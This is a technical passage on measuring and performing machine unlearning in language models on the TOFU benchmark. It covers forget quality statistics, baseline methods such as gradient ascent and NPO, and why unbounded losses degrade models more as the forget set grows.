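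In the untouched models, the gap shrinks from forget01 to forget10 while the score gets far worse. On a logarithmic chart, forget quality therefore starts much lower for the larger tasks, before any unlearning. This also skews averages over the three tasks. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* averages the negative logarithm of forget quality over the tasks, and forget10 accounts for 58% of the total for its untouched 1-billion-parameter model. The paper's combined score multiplies that logarithm by the percentage of utility lost, with lower values better. The untouched model has lost no utility, so it scores zero, the best possible value.

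GUARD-IT's score is lower on forget05 partly because it matches the retrained model less well and partly because the sample is larger. Its gap grew from 0.15 on 2 authors to 0.19 on 10, but even at a gap of 0.15, the forget05 score would have been about 0.022, below the threshold. The paper says that forgetting is harder on the larger split and that the fivefold larger sample gives the test more power, which lowers every p-value. The p-values alone don't show how much each effect contributes.

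Even very good scores can drop a lot when the underlying gap barely changes. *Nullify* reports 0.96 on forget05 and 0.58 on forget10, and the gaps behind those scores are about 0.05 and 0.06.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025), which builds privacy guarantees into training so that later unlearning takes less computation, argues that a fixed threshold of 0.05 suits a dataset of 4,000 examples because it ignores minor shifts but still detects meaningful ones. But the test runs only on the forget set, and the smallest gap it can detect depends on how many questions that set contains. This argument could justify the threshold for one forget-set size at a time, but only if someone had first decided how large a gap matters.

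When Zhang and colleagues extended the forget set from forget10 to sizes of 20% to 90%, they kept computing the truth ratio on forget10's questions, because TOFU had no paraphrased and false answers for the additional authors. The sample size therefore stays the same from 10% upwards, which avoids the problem and makes their forget quality scores comparable across those sizes. However, the scores measure forgetting for only the same 20 authors, so they would not show whether a method forgets those authors better than the rest.

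### Passing without forgetting well

Maini and colleagues point out that a ruined model can earn high forget quality. A model that produces gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. Its truth ratios are then close to 1, not far from the 0.9 typical of a retrained model, so the test may not separate the two. They reply that low model utility identifies such a model. Utility is a harmonic mean that includes one minus the truth ratio on retained questions, so a ratio near 1 on those questions brings the whole score close to zero.

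However, a model that produces nonsense does not always pass. In TOFU's own checks, a model with random weights scored only 0.0005 on forget01 and far lower on the larger sets. The original model, which had not unlearned anything, got the same score on forget01. The test statistic D measures the size of the difference between two distributions but not its direction, so a model that knows too much and one that knows nothing can get the same score.

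Utility also includes no forget-set questions, so it would miss a model that writes fluently about everyone else but produces gibberish whenever someone asks about Carmen Montenegro. Gibberish does not match the retrained model's guesses, and it may even reveal whose data the company removed. Dorna and colleagues therefore use a classifier to estimate whether answers to forget-set questions are gibberish. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* used that classifier to discount a passing score from another method, PDU. PDU reached a forget quality of 0.58 on forget01, but its answers scored 0.42 for fluency, compared with 0.84 for the paper's own method, GUARD-IT. Such false passes are most likely on forget01, where the test allows the widest gap.

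*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves TOFU out of its study of forget-set size, partly because TOFU's p-value hardly separates methods once it exceeds 0.1. Differences above that level do mean little. Forget01 has 40 questions, so D can only move in steps of one fortieth, and a single step from 0.15 to 0.175 lowers the exact p-value from 0.77 to 0.58. A ranking of methods on forget01 by forget quality can therefore depend on the model's result on one question.

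*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) criticizes a more basic practice, using a few fixed answers to represent everything a model might say. It measured the probability that other models assigned to answers written by a retrained model. Models retrained with a different seed assigned them about the same probability as the first retrained model did. Unlearned models assigned them much lower probability overall, although most methods had considerably improved forget quality. So a model can match the retrained one on TOFU's prepared answers and still be unlikely to say what a retrained model would say. The paper proposes FADE, which compares the models' output distributions more broadly, and reports it on all three TOFU splits.

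### Better measures for comparing sizes

The simplest improvement is to publish D beside the p-value, so that readers can see whether a method got worse or the test got stricter. D also depends somewhat on sample size, because short lists differ more by chance. Two independent lists of 40 numbers from the same distribution have an average gap of about 0.18, and two lists of 200 have one of about 0.08. In practice the chance gap is usually smaller, since both models answer the same questions. TOFU's retrained models differed by 0.10 and 0.15 on 40 questions, and by about 0.06 on the 200 they share at forget05. The gap between two retrained models at the same size is therefore a useful baseline. By that baseline, a method with a gap of 0.15 is as close as can be expected at forget01 but noticeably off at forget05.

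Using equal samples removes the difference entirely. The experimenter draws 40 questions at random from each forget set, computes D, repeats this many times and reports the average. A single draw loses some precision on the larger tasks, but averaging restores much of it. If the forget sets are nested, forget01's 40 questions can be used at every size, but they don't cover the other 18 authors. Neither design makes forget01 more informative. Its 40 questions concern only two people, and answers about the same person probably violate the test's assumption of independence, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies.

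It also helps to use several training seeds, both for the unlearning run and for the starting model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trains its own starting models on TOFU, using the same recipe as the model that Dorna and colleagues distribute, so that its conclusions don't depend on a single starting model. The retrained model should also be trained with several seeds because every forget quality score depends on it.

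Averaging p-values over seeds can hide failed runs. If one run out of five scores 0.5 and the other four score 0.0001, the average is about 0.1, which passes even though four of the five models failed. Zhang and colleagues average forget quality over five seeds, so a point on their charts may hide such a split. Averaging D is much less risky because D does not vary over many orders of magnitude.

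Direct measures of recall avoid the test completely. Two of them did well when Dorna and colleagues compared 12 measures of unlearning on more than 450 models:

- Exact memorization is the share of tokens in the true answer that the model would itself have chosen as most likely, given the tokens before them.
- Extraction strength is based on how much of the true answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Montenegro's answer has ten words. If the model needs the first eight before it adds "Historical Fiction", extraction strength is about 0.2. If it needs none, the score is 1.

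The forgetting and utility scores are both averages over questions. A larger forget set makes them more precise without biasing them up or down, as a comparison across sizes requires.

Dorna and colleagues tested each measure for faithfulness and robustness. To test faithfulness, they trained 30 models on the forget10 facts in various formats and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checked how well the measure distinguished the two groups. To test robustness, they took about 400 unlearned models and either compressed their weights to 4 bits or briefly trained them on the forget set again. A measure scores lower if compression restores supposedly forgotten knowledge, or if an unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained model learns.

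| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The truth ratio is the most faithful of the 12 metrics but does poorly on relearning, so it often indicates successful unlearning when the knowledge is still easy to recover. Dorna and colleagues use a slightly different version from TOFU's. They divide the probability of the true answer by the sum of the true and false probabilities, so a higher value means more knowledge. They also paraphrase the questions, because TOFU's evaluation reuses the training questions word for word.

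The comparison has limits as a guide for size studies. It uses only forget10 and one model, Llama-3.2-1B, so nobody knows whether the ranking holds for 40 questions. The 12 measures don't include forget quality, so the truth ratio's good results are weak evidence about the p-value computed from it. The robustness tests also leave out models that lost more than 20% of their utility. Extraction strength may be low in a collapsed model simply because the model can't complete any sentence, so, like forget quality, it needs to be reported with a utility score.

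Measures of direct recall also need a target score. Dorna and colleagues combine four measures into a memorization score, where higher means more forgotten. Their retrained model scores only 0.31, because a good guess at a formulaic answer gets many of the words right, while gradient difference scores 0.97. A higher score is therefore an improvement only up to the retrained model's score, which may change with the authors in the forget set, so each forget-set size needs its own target.

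No single measure has replaced forget quality. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) replaced it in its main TOFU result with the harmonic mean of the memorization and utility scores, plus a fluency check. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) ranks methods the same way and reports forget quality separately, while *Nullify* and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* still use forget quality as a main score. When a result gives only a p-value, a reader who knows the number of questions, n, can estimate the gap as D = √(ln(2/p)/n). This estimate is accurate for low p-values but poor for those above about 0.8.

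## Gradient ascent at 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU

Gradient ascent and three related methods were the first tested on TOFU, and papers on newer methods still use them as baselines. In most experiments, gradient ascent changes the model too little to pass the forgetting test when the forget set is 1% of the authors, and it destroys the model at 10%. At 5% it occasionally passes, but by then the model has lost much of what it should keep. Adding a retain loss protects the model's language ability and general knowledge for longer, but does much less to protect what it knows about the other invented authors, who most resemble the ones it has to forget.

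### TOFU's four baselines

Let L(F) be the average prediction loss on the forget set and L(R) the average loss on the retain set. Maini and colleagues trained models with four different objectives:

- Gradient ascent minimizes −L(F), which raises the loss on the forget set. It uses no other data.
- Gradient difference minimizes −L(F) + L(R), so the model also trains on correct answers about the retained authors.
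- KL minimization minimizes −L(F) + K(R). K(R) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's. It is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability.
- Refusal training minimizes L(F′) + L(R). F′ contains the forget set's questions, each paired with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer".

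Refusal training doesn't use gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues call it preference optimization, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. They also tried DPO but found it unstable.

"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" published these results in January 2024, from five-epoch runs on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Both models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. They led later researchers to look for other losses.

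### The 2024 results

When the forget set was 1% of TOFU, the models retained their utility but did not forget enough. Passing requires a forget quality of 0.05, but none of the four methods exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B, and forget quality stayed below 0.001 on Phi-1.5.

At 5%, several final models had high forget quality. Some Llama-2-7B checkpoints from gradient ascent came very close to the retrained model on this score, but their utility was low. At 10%, the models with high forget quality were unusable.

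In one run at 5%, which used gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, the model lost more knowledge of subjects closer to the forget set. Maini and colleagues tracked ROUGE on each set of questions. The score for retained invented authors dropped sharply, along with the score for the forgotten ones. The score for real authors fell less, and the score for world facts hardly changed.

Maini and colleagues call this knowledge entanglement. It is not very surprising on TOFU, because the model learned about the forgotten and retained authors together, from questions in the same style. In other runs, the scores for all the sets fell to almost nothing together, and the model wrote gibberish. The answer about Raven Marais that ended in "running running running" came from KL minimization on Llama-2-7B.

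### A rerun with ten epochs

Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with twice as many epochs and five random seeds. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B and kept TOFU's learning rate and batch size. They tested gradient ascent alone, with a retain loss (which TOFU calls gradient difference), and with a KL term.

At forget01, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update step and then collapsed. Adding a retain loss did not delay the peak. At forget05 and forget10, forget quality rose at first but stayed below 0.05, then fell to a tiny fraction of its peak.

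Zhang and colleagues named this pattern catastrophic collapse. Utility drops quickly to zero, while forget quality improves briefly and then drops once the model has gone far past the point where it resembled the retrained one.

Others have since seen the same sequence. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) tracked gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimization during training on forget05, again with Llama-2-7B. With all three methods, forget quality first rose, then utility dropped suddenly, and then forget quality collapsed.

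### Can a baseline pass at 1%?

Maini and colleagues found that no baseline passed at forget01, while Zhang and colleagues report that some did. Gradient ascent was probably one of those that passed, since Zhang and colleagues specify the two larger tasks when they report that its peaks fell short of 0.05.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because forget01 has only 40 questions. In the exact version of TOFU's test, a p-value below 0.01 means a gap of at least 15 questions out of 40 between the two models' truth-ratio distributions, and a p-value above 0.05 means a gap of at most 12. Before unlearning, the gap on Llama-2-7B is 18. So the two papers disagree about whether unlearning closed the gap by at most three questions or at least six.

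Several differences between the experiments could account for that:

- **Length.** TOFU's run lasted only about six steps, which is where gradient ascent peaked in the rerun, so it may have ended just before the best moment. The ten-epoch trial used Phi-1.5, so there is no longer TOFU run on Llama to compare.
- **Model.** Chat training may change how a model divides probability between true and false answers. Neither paper compares the chat version with the ordinary one.
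- **Seeds.** Zhang and colleagues average the p-values of five runs, so one good run could lift the average above 0.05.
- **Evaluation.** Zhang and colleagues checked the model after every step instead of every epoch. With so few steps per epoch at forget01, this probably matters least.

Zhang and colleagues report each method at its peak, but that alone can't explain the conflict, because Maini and colleagues found no value above 0.01 at any epoch.

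A later rerun supports the original result. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of 0.0013 for both gradient ascent and gradient difference at forget01 on Llama-2-7B, and 0.0068 for refusal training. On Phi-1.5, forget quality was 0.0030 both before and after gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent can probably pass at 1%, but only for a few steps and only in some runs. Researchers could test this directly by running both versions of Llama-2-7B for ten epochs, checking them after every step and publishing the results for each seed separately.

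### What a retain loss repairs

Maini and colleagues found that methods using the retain set did better than those without it, and the cleanest comparison is between gradient difference and gradient ascent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed numbers for that pair. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each chosen layer. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how much the layer can change. Cha and colleagues had expected this limit to make unlearning more stable.

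Training ran for five epochs, as in TOFU, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the results at rank 16. The columns for the four groups of questions contain ROUGE scores. The second row is for the model retrained without the 20 authors in forget10.

| Model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
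| Untouched (scored on forget10) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Retrained (scored on forget10) | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, forget01 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gradient ascent, forget05 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gradient ascent, forget10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gradient difference, forget01 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
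| Gradient difference, forget05 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gradient difference, forget10 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Neither baseline had much effect at forget01. Cha and colleagues call forgetting 1% of the authors "fairly straightforward", but the models still answered questions about those authors almost perfectly after unlearning. They kept their utility because they had hardly changed.

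At forget05, gradient ascent roughly halved the model's scores on both the forgotten and the retained authors. Its scores on real authors and world facts barely fell. At forget10, which also meant twice as many update steps, every score fell to zero.

The retain loss clearly helped at forget10. With gradient difference, the model could still answer most questions about real authors and the world, so it had kept its ability to use language and most of its general knowledge. But it had lost the 180 retained authors almost as completely as the forgotten ones, scoring 0.44 on the retained authors and 0.39 on the forgotten ones. The retrained model scored 0.98 and 0.40 on the same two groups, so comparing the two models only on the forgotten authors would miss this loss.

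The kind of retain term also matters. KL minimization, which keeps the model close to its original predictions instead of training it on correct answers, ended at a utility of 0.54 on forget05 and 0.00 on forget10, almost the same as gradient ascent with no retain term.

A lower adapter rank preserved more utility, mainly because the model unlearned less. On forget10, gradient difference kept a utility of 0.62 at rank 4, but the model still scored 0.82 on the authors it should have forgotten. Utility fell to 0.56 at rank 8, 0.44 at rank 16 and 0.38 at rank 32. With plain gradient ascent, utility was 0.39 at rank 4 and zero at rank 8. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) also describes persistent failures of gradient difference with low-rank adapters, and attributes them to weights and gradients that can grow uncontrollably.

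Whether gradient ascent passed at 5% also depended on the rank. At rank 16 its forget quality was about 10⁻⁹. At rank 32 it was 0.11, a clear pass, but utility had dropped to 0.34 and the model scored 0.44 on both forgotten and retained authors. The average truth ratio had risen from 0.62 to 0.69, close to the retrained model's 0.67. The model seems to have passed because training happened to stop while its truth ratios were moving through the retrained model's range.

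The two 2024 papers also report different results at 5%. Maini and colleagues saw high forget quality in several final models, but gradient ascent never passed in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues. If a pass depends on stopping at the right moment, small differences in training could produce either result.

### Reruns from 2026

Newer experiments confirm that larger forget sets are harder for this family, but they make the pattern at 1% less clear. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tested KL minimization and refusal training on Llama-3.1-8B at all three sizes. Its refusal training replaces TOFU's retain loss with a KL term. The paper measures forgetting by "forget efficacy" (higher is better), not by TOFU's p-value. The table lists its results beside those of Wang and colleagues, who cover only the 1% and 5% tasks and use the older Llama-2-7B.

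| Method | Utility at 1% | Utility at 5% | Utility at 10% | Forgetting at 1% | Forgetting at 5% | Forgetting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-8B, forget efficacy* (*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*) | | | | | | |
| KL minimization | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Refusal training with a KL term | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| *Llama-2-7B, forget quality* (Wang and colleagues) | | | | | | |
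| Untouched | 0.63 | 0.63 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.56 | 0.49 | – | 1 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 1 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻¹² | – |
| Refusal training | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 7 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |

KL minimization seriously harmed Llama-3.1-8B even at 1%, leaving its utility at 0.36, while the other methods in the same comparison scored between 0.68 and 0.79. Forgetting just two authors can therefore damage a model. It did little damage in the 2024 experiments at least partly because the models received so little training on the forget set.

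Utility was also higher at 10% than at 5%, so the damage did not grow steadily with forget-set size. The larger task trains on more retained examples, which may have let the model recover utility, as some of TOFU's runs did late in training. But the forgetting score at 10% was close to zero, so unlearning failed there too.

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison at equal forgetting. After gradient ascent, the model's ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was nearly the same at forget01 (0.61) and forget05 (0.58), but its score on the retained authors was 0.91 at forget01 and 0.66 at forget05. Forgetting ten authors therefore lowered performance on the retained authors much more than forgetting two about as well. With gradient difference, the retained score at forget05 was 0.76, but the score on the forgotten authors was also higher (0.63), which indicates slightly less forgetting.

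At 10%, plain gradient ascent also fails on a newer model. *Unlearned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoints on TOFU forget10*, published by the Hugging Face user 9parthupman, includes two gradient-ascent models that both diverged, with a training loss of around −100 and degenerate output. Uniform guessing among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about −12 on this scale, so training had made the true answers far less likely than random guessing would.

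Refusal training fails differently, because the model can learn to refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, or with DPO, output "I don't know" in response to commonsense questions. Cha and colleagues' DPO results suggest that such a model may retain the answers. On forget05, at rank 16, the DPO model's ROUGE score on retained authors fell to 0.44, but it still gave the correct answers a typical probability of 0.93 per token. On forgotten authors, its ROUGE score was 0.17 and the probability was 0.91.

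## Why unbounded losses degrade fastest as the forget set grows

Gradient ascent minimizes a loss that has no lower bound, so training keeps changing the model long after it has forgotten the examples. When the number of epochs is fixed, a larger forget set means more of these extra steps. NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, so extra steps should do less harm.

The effect of forget-set size also depends on how similar the examples are. Templated biographies have a great deal in common, so each update that lowers the probability of one answer also lowers the probability of others, and these reductions accumulate as the set grows. If the examples had nothing in common, a forget set ten times as large would not lower the probability of any single answer further.

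### A loss with no minimum

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the current model gives to answer y when asked question x. Gradient ascent minimizes the average log-probability of the true answers in the forget set F:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is about −23 at 10⁻¹⁰ and −230 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model will practically never produce an answer with either probability, but the loss still falls by about 207 between the two.

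An unbounded loss could be harmless if its gradient faded, because training would then slow to a crawl. This one doesn't fade. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cha and colleagues derive how the log-probability of the true token y depends on the logit z of each token v:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -p_v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

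The push on the true token is therefore 0.01 when the model gives it a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when the model gives it 0.01. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the tokens the model has already forgotten. Ordinary training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so its push shrinks towards 0 as the probability rises towards 1.

Zhang and colleagues analyze a linear softmax classifier. Once it has forgotten an example, the gradient for the true class's weights stays approximately equal to the input x, so each further step moves the weights by about the same amount.

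The second line of the formula shows that each wrong token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one rises most and soon takes almost all of the gain. This feedback probably partly explains why collapsed models repeat a single word, as in the answer about Raven Marais.

### How NPO's push fades

NPO compares the current model with the model before unlearning, π_ref:

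$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as gradient ascent's, except that each example has a weight

$$W = \frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

W starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes less probable. The positive number β controls how soon this happens. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent as β goes to 0.

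The table gives W, calculated from the formula, for an answer of 20 tokens that each start with a probability of 0.90. π is the probability of the whole answer, so it falls by many orders of magnitude while the individual tokens are still fairly likely.

| Answer's probability, relative to the start | Probability per token | W at β = 1 | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
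| 10⁻¹ | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻² | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.51 | 0.00002 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.28 | almost 0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.09 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With gradient ascent, every entry would be 1. At β = 0.01, the NPO value is still close to 1 after each token has become ten times less likely.

NPO also starts out as gradient ascent whatever the value of β. On forget05, *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) found that most weights were still near 1 in the first epoch, so NPO can do some of the same early damage as gradient ascent. The fade also has a drawback. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which uses gradients to estimate how each unlearning step affects performance, found that NPO did less harm than gradient ascent to what the model should keep, but also forgot less strongly.

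A lower bound on the loss is not enough to keep the weights from growing. NPO's loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability is exactly zero, which would take infinite logits, so it has no minimum at finite weights either. The same happens in logistic regression when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. The loss never drops below zero, but *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes how the weights still grow to infinity. The important difference between gradient ascent and NPO is therefore how fast they move the model.

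### What Theorem 2 proves

Zhang and colleagues compare the two speeds in Theorem 2 of their paper. The theorem covers a logistic model, which chooses between two answers and computes the log-odds of one of them as the inner product of an input x and the weights. It makes these assumptions:

- Training is plain gradient descent with step size η, and every step uses all n forget examples. For NPO, η is at most 1.
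- The model has at least as many weights as there are forget examples, and the inputs are linearly independent.
- The lengths of the inputs lie between two positive constants, and the starting weights are not too large.
- The examples are nearly unrelated: the inner product of any two inputs is at most a constant divided by n.

After t steps, the model's displacement D from its starting point grows as

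$$D_{GA} \sim \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad D_{NPO} \sim \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{C\eta t}{n}\right)$$

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds of this form for each method, with constants (such as C) that don't depend on n or t. Gradient ascent diverges linearly and NPO logarithmically.

The growth is logarithmic because the weight W shrinks as unlearning proceeds. Once the log-odds of an answer have fallen by s, W is roughly proportional to e^(−βs), and so is the amount the next step adds to s. With a single example, s therefore grows as log(1 + Cηt)/β. NPO needs a number of steps exponential in t to move as far as gradient ascent does in t steps.

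Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data, with 200 forget examples, 1,000 retain examples and plain gradient descent. The model had only 128 trainable weights, too few for the theorem's assumptions. Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, came close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps, but its predictions on the retain set kept moving further from the retrained model's. With NPO and a retain loss, those predictions drifted slowly and then stabilized. When the forget and retain inputs had different averages, NPO was more stable even though its learning rate was ten times as high.

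### From the number of steps to the size of the forget set

Zhang and colleagues do not apply the theorem to forget-set size. The argument that follows is an inference from it, not a published result.

D is the square root of the sum of squared changes in log-odds on the n forget examples, not the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. Dividing it by √n gives the typical shift per example, which is ηt/n for gradient ascent and log(1 + Cηt/n) for NPO. Two lemmas in the proof give the same rates for every example, so the average doesn't hide a few extreme shifts.

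Both expressions depend on t and n only through t/n. With E epochs and batches of B examples, the number of steps is t = En/B, so t/n = E/B and the size of the forget set cancels out. The theorem doesn't cover small batches, but a direct count gives the same answer. Each example appears once per epoch and lowers its own log-odds by an amount proportional to η/B. If the other examples don't affect its log-odds, E epochs lower them by the same amount in a set of 40 as in a set of 400.

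Suppose instead that all the inputs are identical and have the same answer. Each step pushes the same log-odds at full strength, whichever examples are in the batch. The shift is proportional to t for gradient ascent and to log(1 + t) for NPO, with the constants set to 1. The next table shows these shifts for five epochs of TOFU, as multiples of the shift at forget01.

| Task | Steps | Either method, unrelated examples | Gradient ascent, identical examples | NPO, identical examples |
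|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| forget05 | 31 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| forget10 | 63 | 1 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

NPO's figures depend on the constant inside the logarithm. If that constant were 0.01 instead of 1, going from 6 to 63 steps would multiply NPO's shift by 8.4, nearly the same factor as for gradient ascent. NPO gains its advantage only once the model has forgotten enough for W to drop.

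Real examples lie between these extremes. Suppose that every input consists of a part s that all the biographies share and a part u of its own, with all these parts at right angles to each other. If each forget example gets a push of 1 whenever it appears, gradient ascent shifts the log-odds by

$$\text{forgotten: } \frac{E\eta}{B}\left(n|s|^2 + |u|^2\right), \qquad \text{retained: } \frac{E\eta}{B}\,n|s|^2$$

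The retained examples move because they also contain s, though this shared part can be very small. If each input has a squared length of 1 and the shared part accounts for 1% of it, the shifts, in units of Eη/B, are as follows.

| Forget examples | Shift of a forgotten answer | Shift of a retained answer | Retained shift as a share of forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 200 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 67% |
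| 400 | 4.99 | 4.00 | 80% |

With 40 examples, most of the change is in the facts to forget, but with 400, the accumulated updates to the shared part dominate, and the retained biographies change almost as much as the forgotten ones. The theorem's last assumption points to the same difficulty. It allows less similarity between examples as n grows, so two inputs that count as nearly unrelated in a small forget set may be too similar in a large one.

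*Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that one small step of gradient ascent on the forgotten data changes the loss on any other data by approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. If the forgotten and retained data have gradients that point in similar directions, the step raises the loss on both.

TOFU's templated biographies probably overlap in this way. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in forget10's questions and answers also occur in the retain set. This measures shared wording, so it is only indirect evidence about gradients. The most direct test of this argument would be to measure the inner products at TOFU's three sizes, which nobody has done.

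*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) finds that such dependence can by itself make the approach fail. When the forget set is a random sample, worse performance on it also means worse performance on test data. In logistic regression, alternating ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set can leave the model further from the retrained one than before unlearning.

### Does the argument survive AdamW?

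Theorem 2 assumes plain gradient descent, but unlearning experiments mostly use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdamW without its running averages and weight decay is sign descent. Every weight then moves by exactly the learning rate at each step, and the gradient determines only the direction.

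This changes little for gradient ascent, whose steps were already about constant in size, but it is a serious objection for NPO. If all forget examples are identical, NPO's gradient is W times gradient ascent's. Because W is positive, the signs agree and sign descent takes exactly the same steps for both losses, so the logarithm disappears in the case where it should help most.

AdamW is less extreme than sign descent because it scales each update using a running average of squared gradients. At its usual settings, that average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, far more than a typical TOFU run. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for ten steps and then 0.01 for fifty. After those 60 steps, AdamW is still dividing by about 0.4, so the weight moves by about 3% of the learning rate, compared with 100% under sign descent. In short runs, much of the decline in NPO's gradient therefore still shows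 up as smaller updates, though this effect would gradually disappear in a much longer run.

AdamW also rescales the batch as a whole, so it doesn't change how much each example contributes relative to the others. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when some data sources had much larger gradients than others, Adam (AdamW's predecessor) removed the risk of divergence, but the same sources still dominated training.

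Relative weights matter most when the batch also contains retained examples. As NPO's weight W on the forget examples falls, the retain loss makes up more of the gradient and has more influence on the direction of the step. Gradient ascent keeps the forget examples at full weight. Under AdamW, NPO should therefore benefit much more from the falling weight when it has a retain loss. That fits the MUSE results, where NPO and gradient ascent without a retain loss both reduced the retain-set score to zero within an epoch.

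NPO usually preserves more utility than gradient difference under AdamW, but not always. Choi and colleagues tested both methods with this optimizer on TOFU. Utility on Llama-3.2-1B started at 0.61. At forget05 it fell to 0.48 with both methods, and at forget10 it fell to 0.45 with gradient difference and 0.59 with NPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, utility started at 0.67. At forget05 it fell to 0.36 with gradient difference and 0.60 with NPO. At forget10 it was 0.63 with gradient difference and 0.66 with NPO, but gradient difference had forgotten very little in that run.

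These results don't establish the logarithmic rate. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam and gradient descent reach different solutions in logistic regression, the setting of Theorem 2. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that Adam's solution can also change when each step uses one example instead of the whole dataset. Theorem 2 would need a new proof for AdamW, and perhaps another for small batches.

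### Why a retain loss can fail

Gradient difference minimizes −L(F) + λL(R), where λ is a fixed weight on the retain loss, set to 1 in TOFU. The retain loss can't fall below zero, but −L(F) has no lower bound, so the sum has none either.

Suppose an update raises the forget loss from 20 to 60 and the retain loss from 0.1 to 10. A retain loss of 10 gives the correct tokens a typical probability of 0.00005, so the model is useless. Yet the combined loss has improved from −19.9 to −50. With λ = 5, this update would make the combined loss worse, but one that raised the forget loss to 110 and the retain loss to 10 would improve it.

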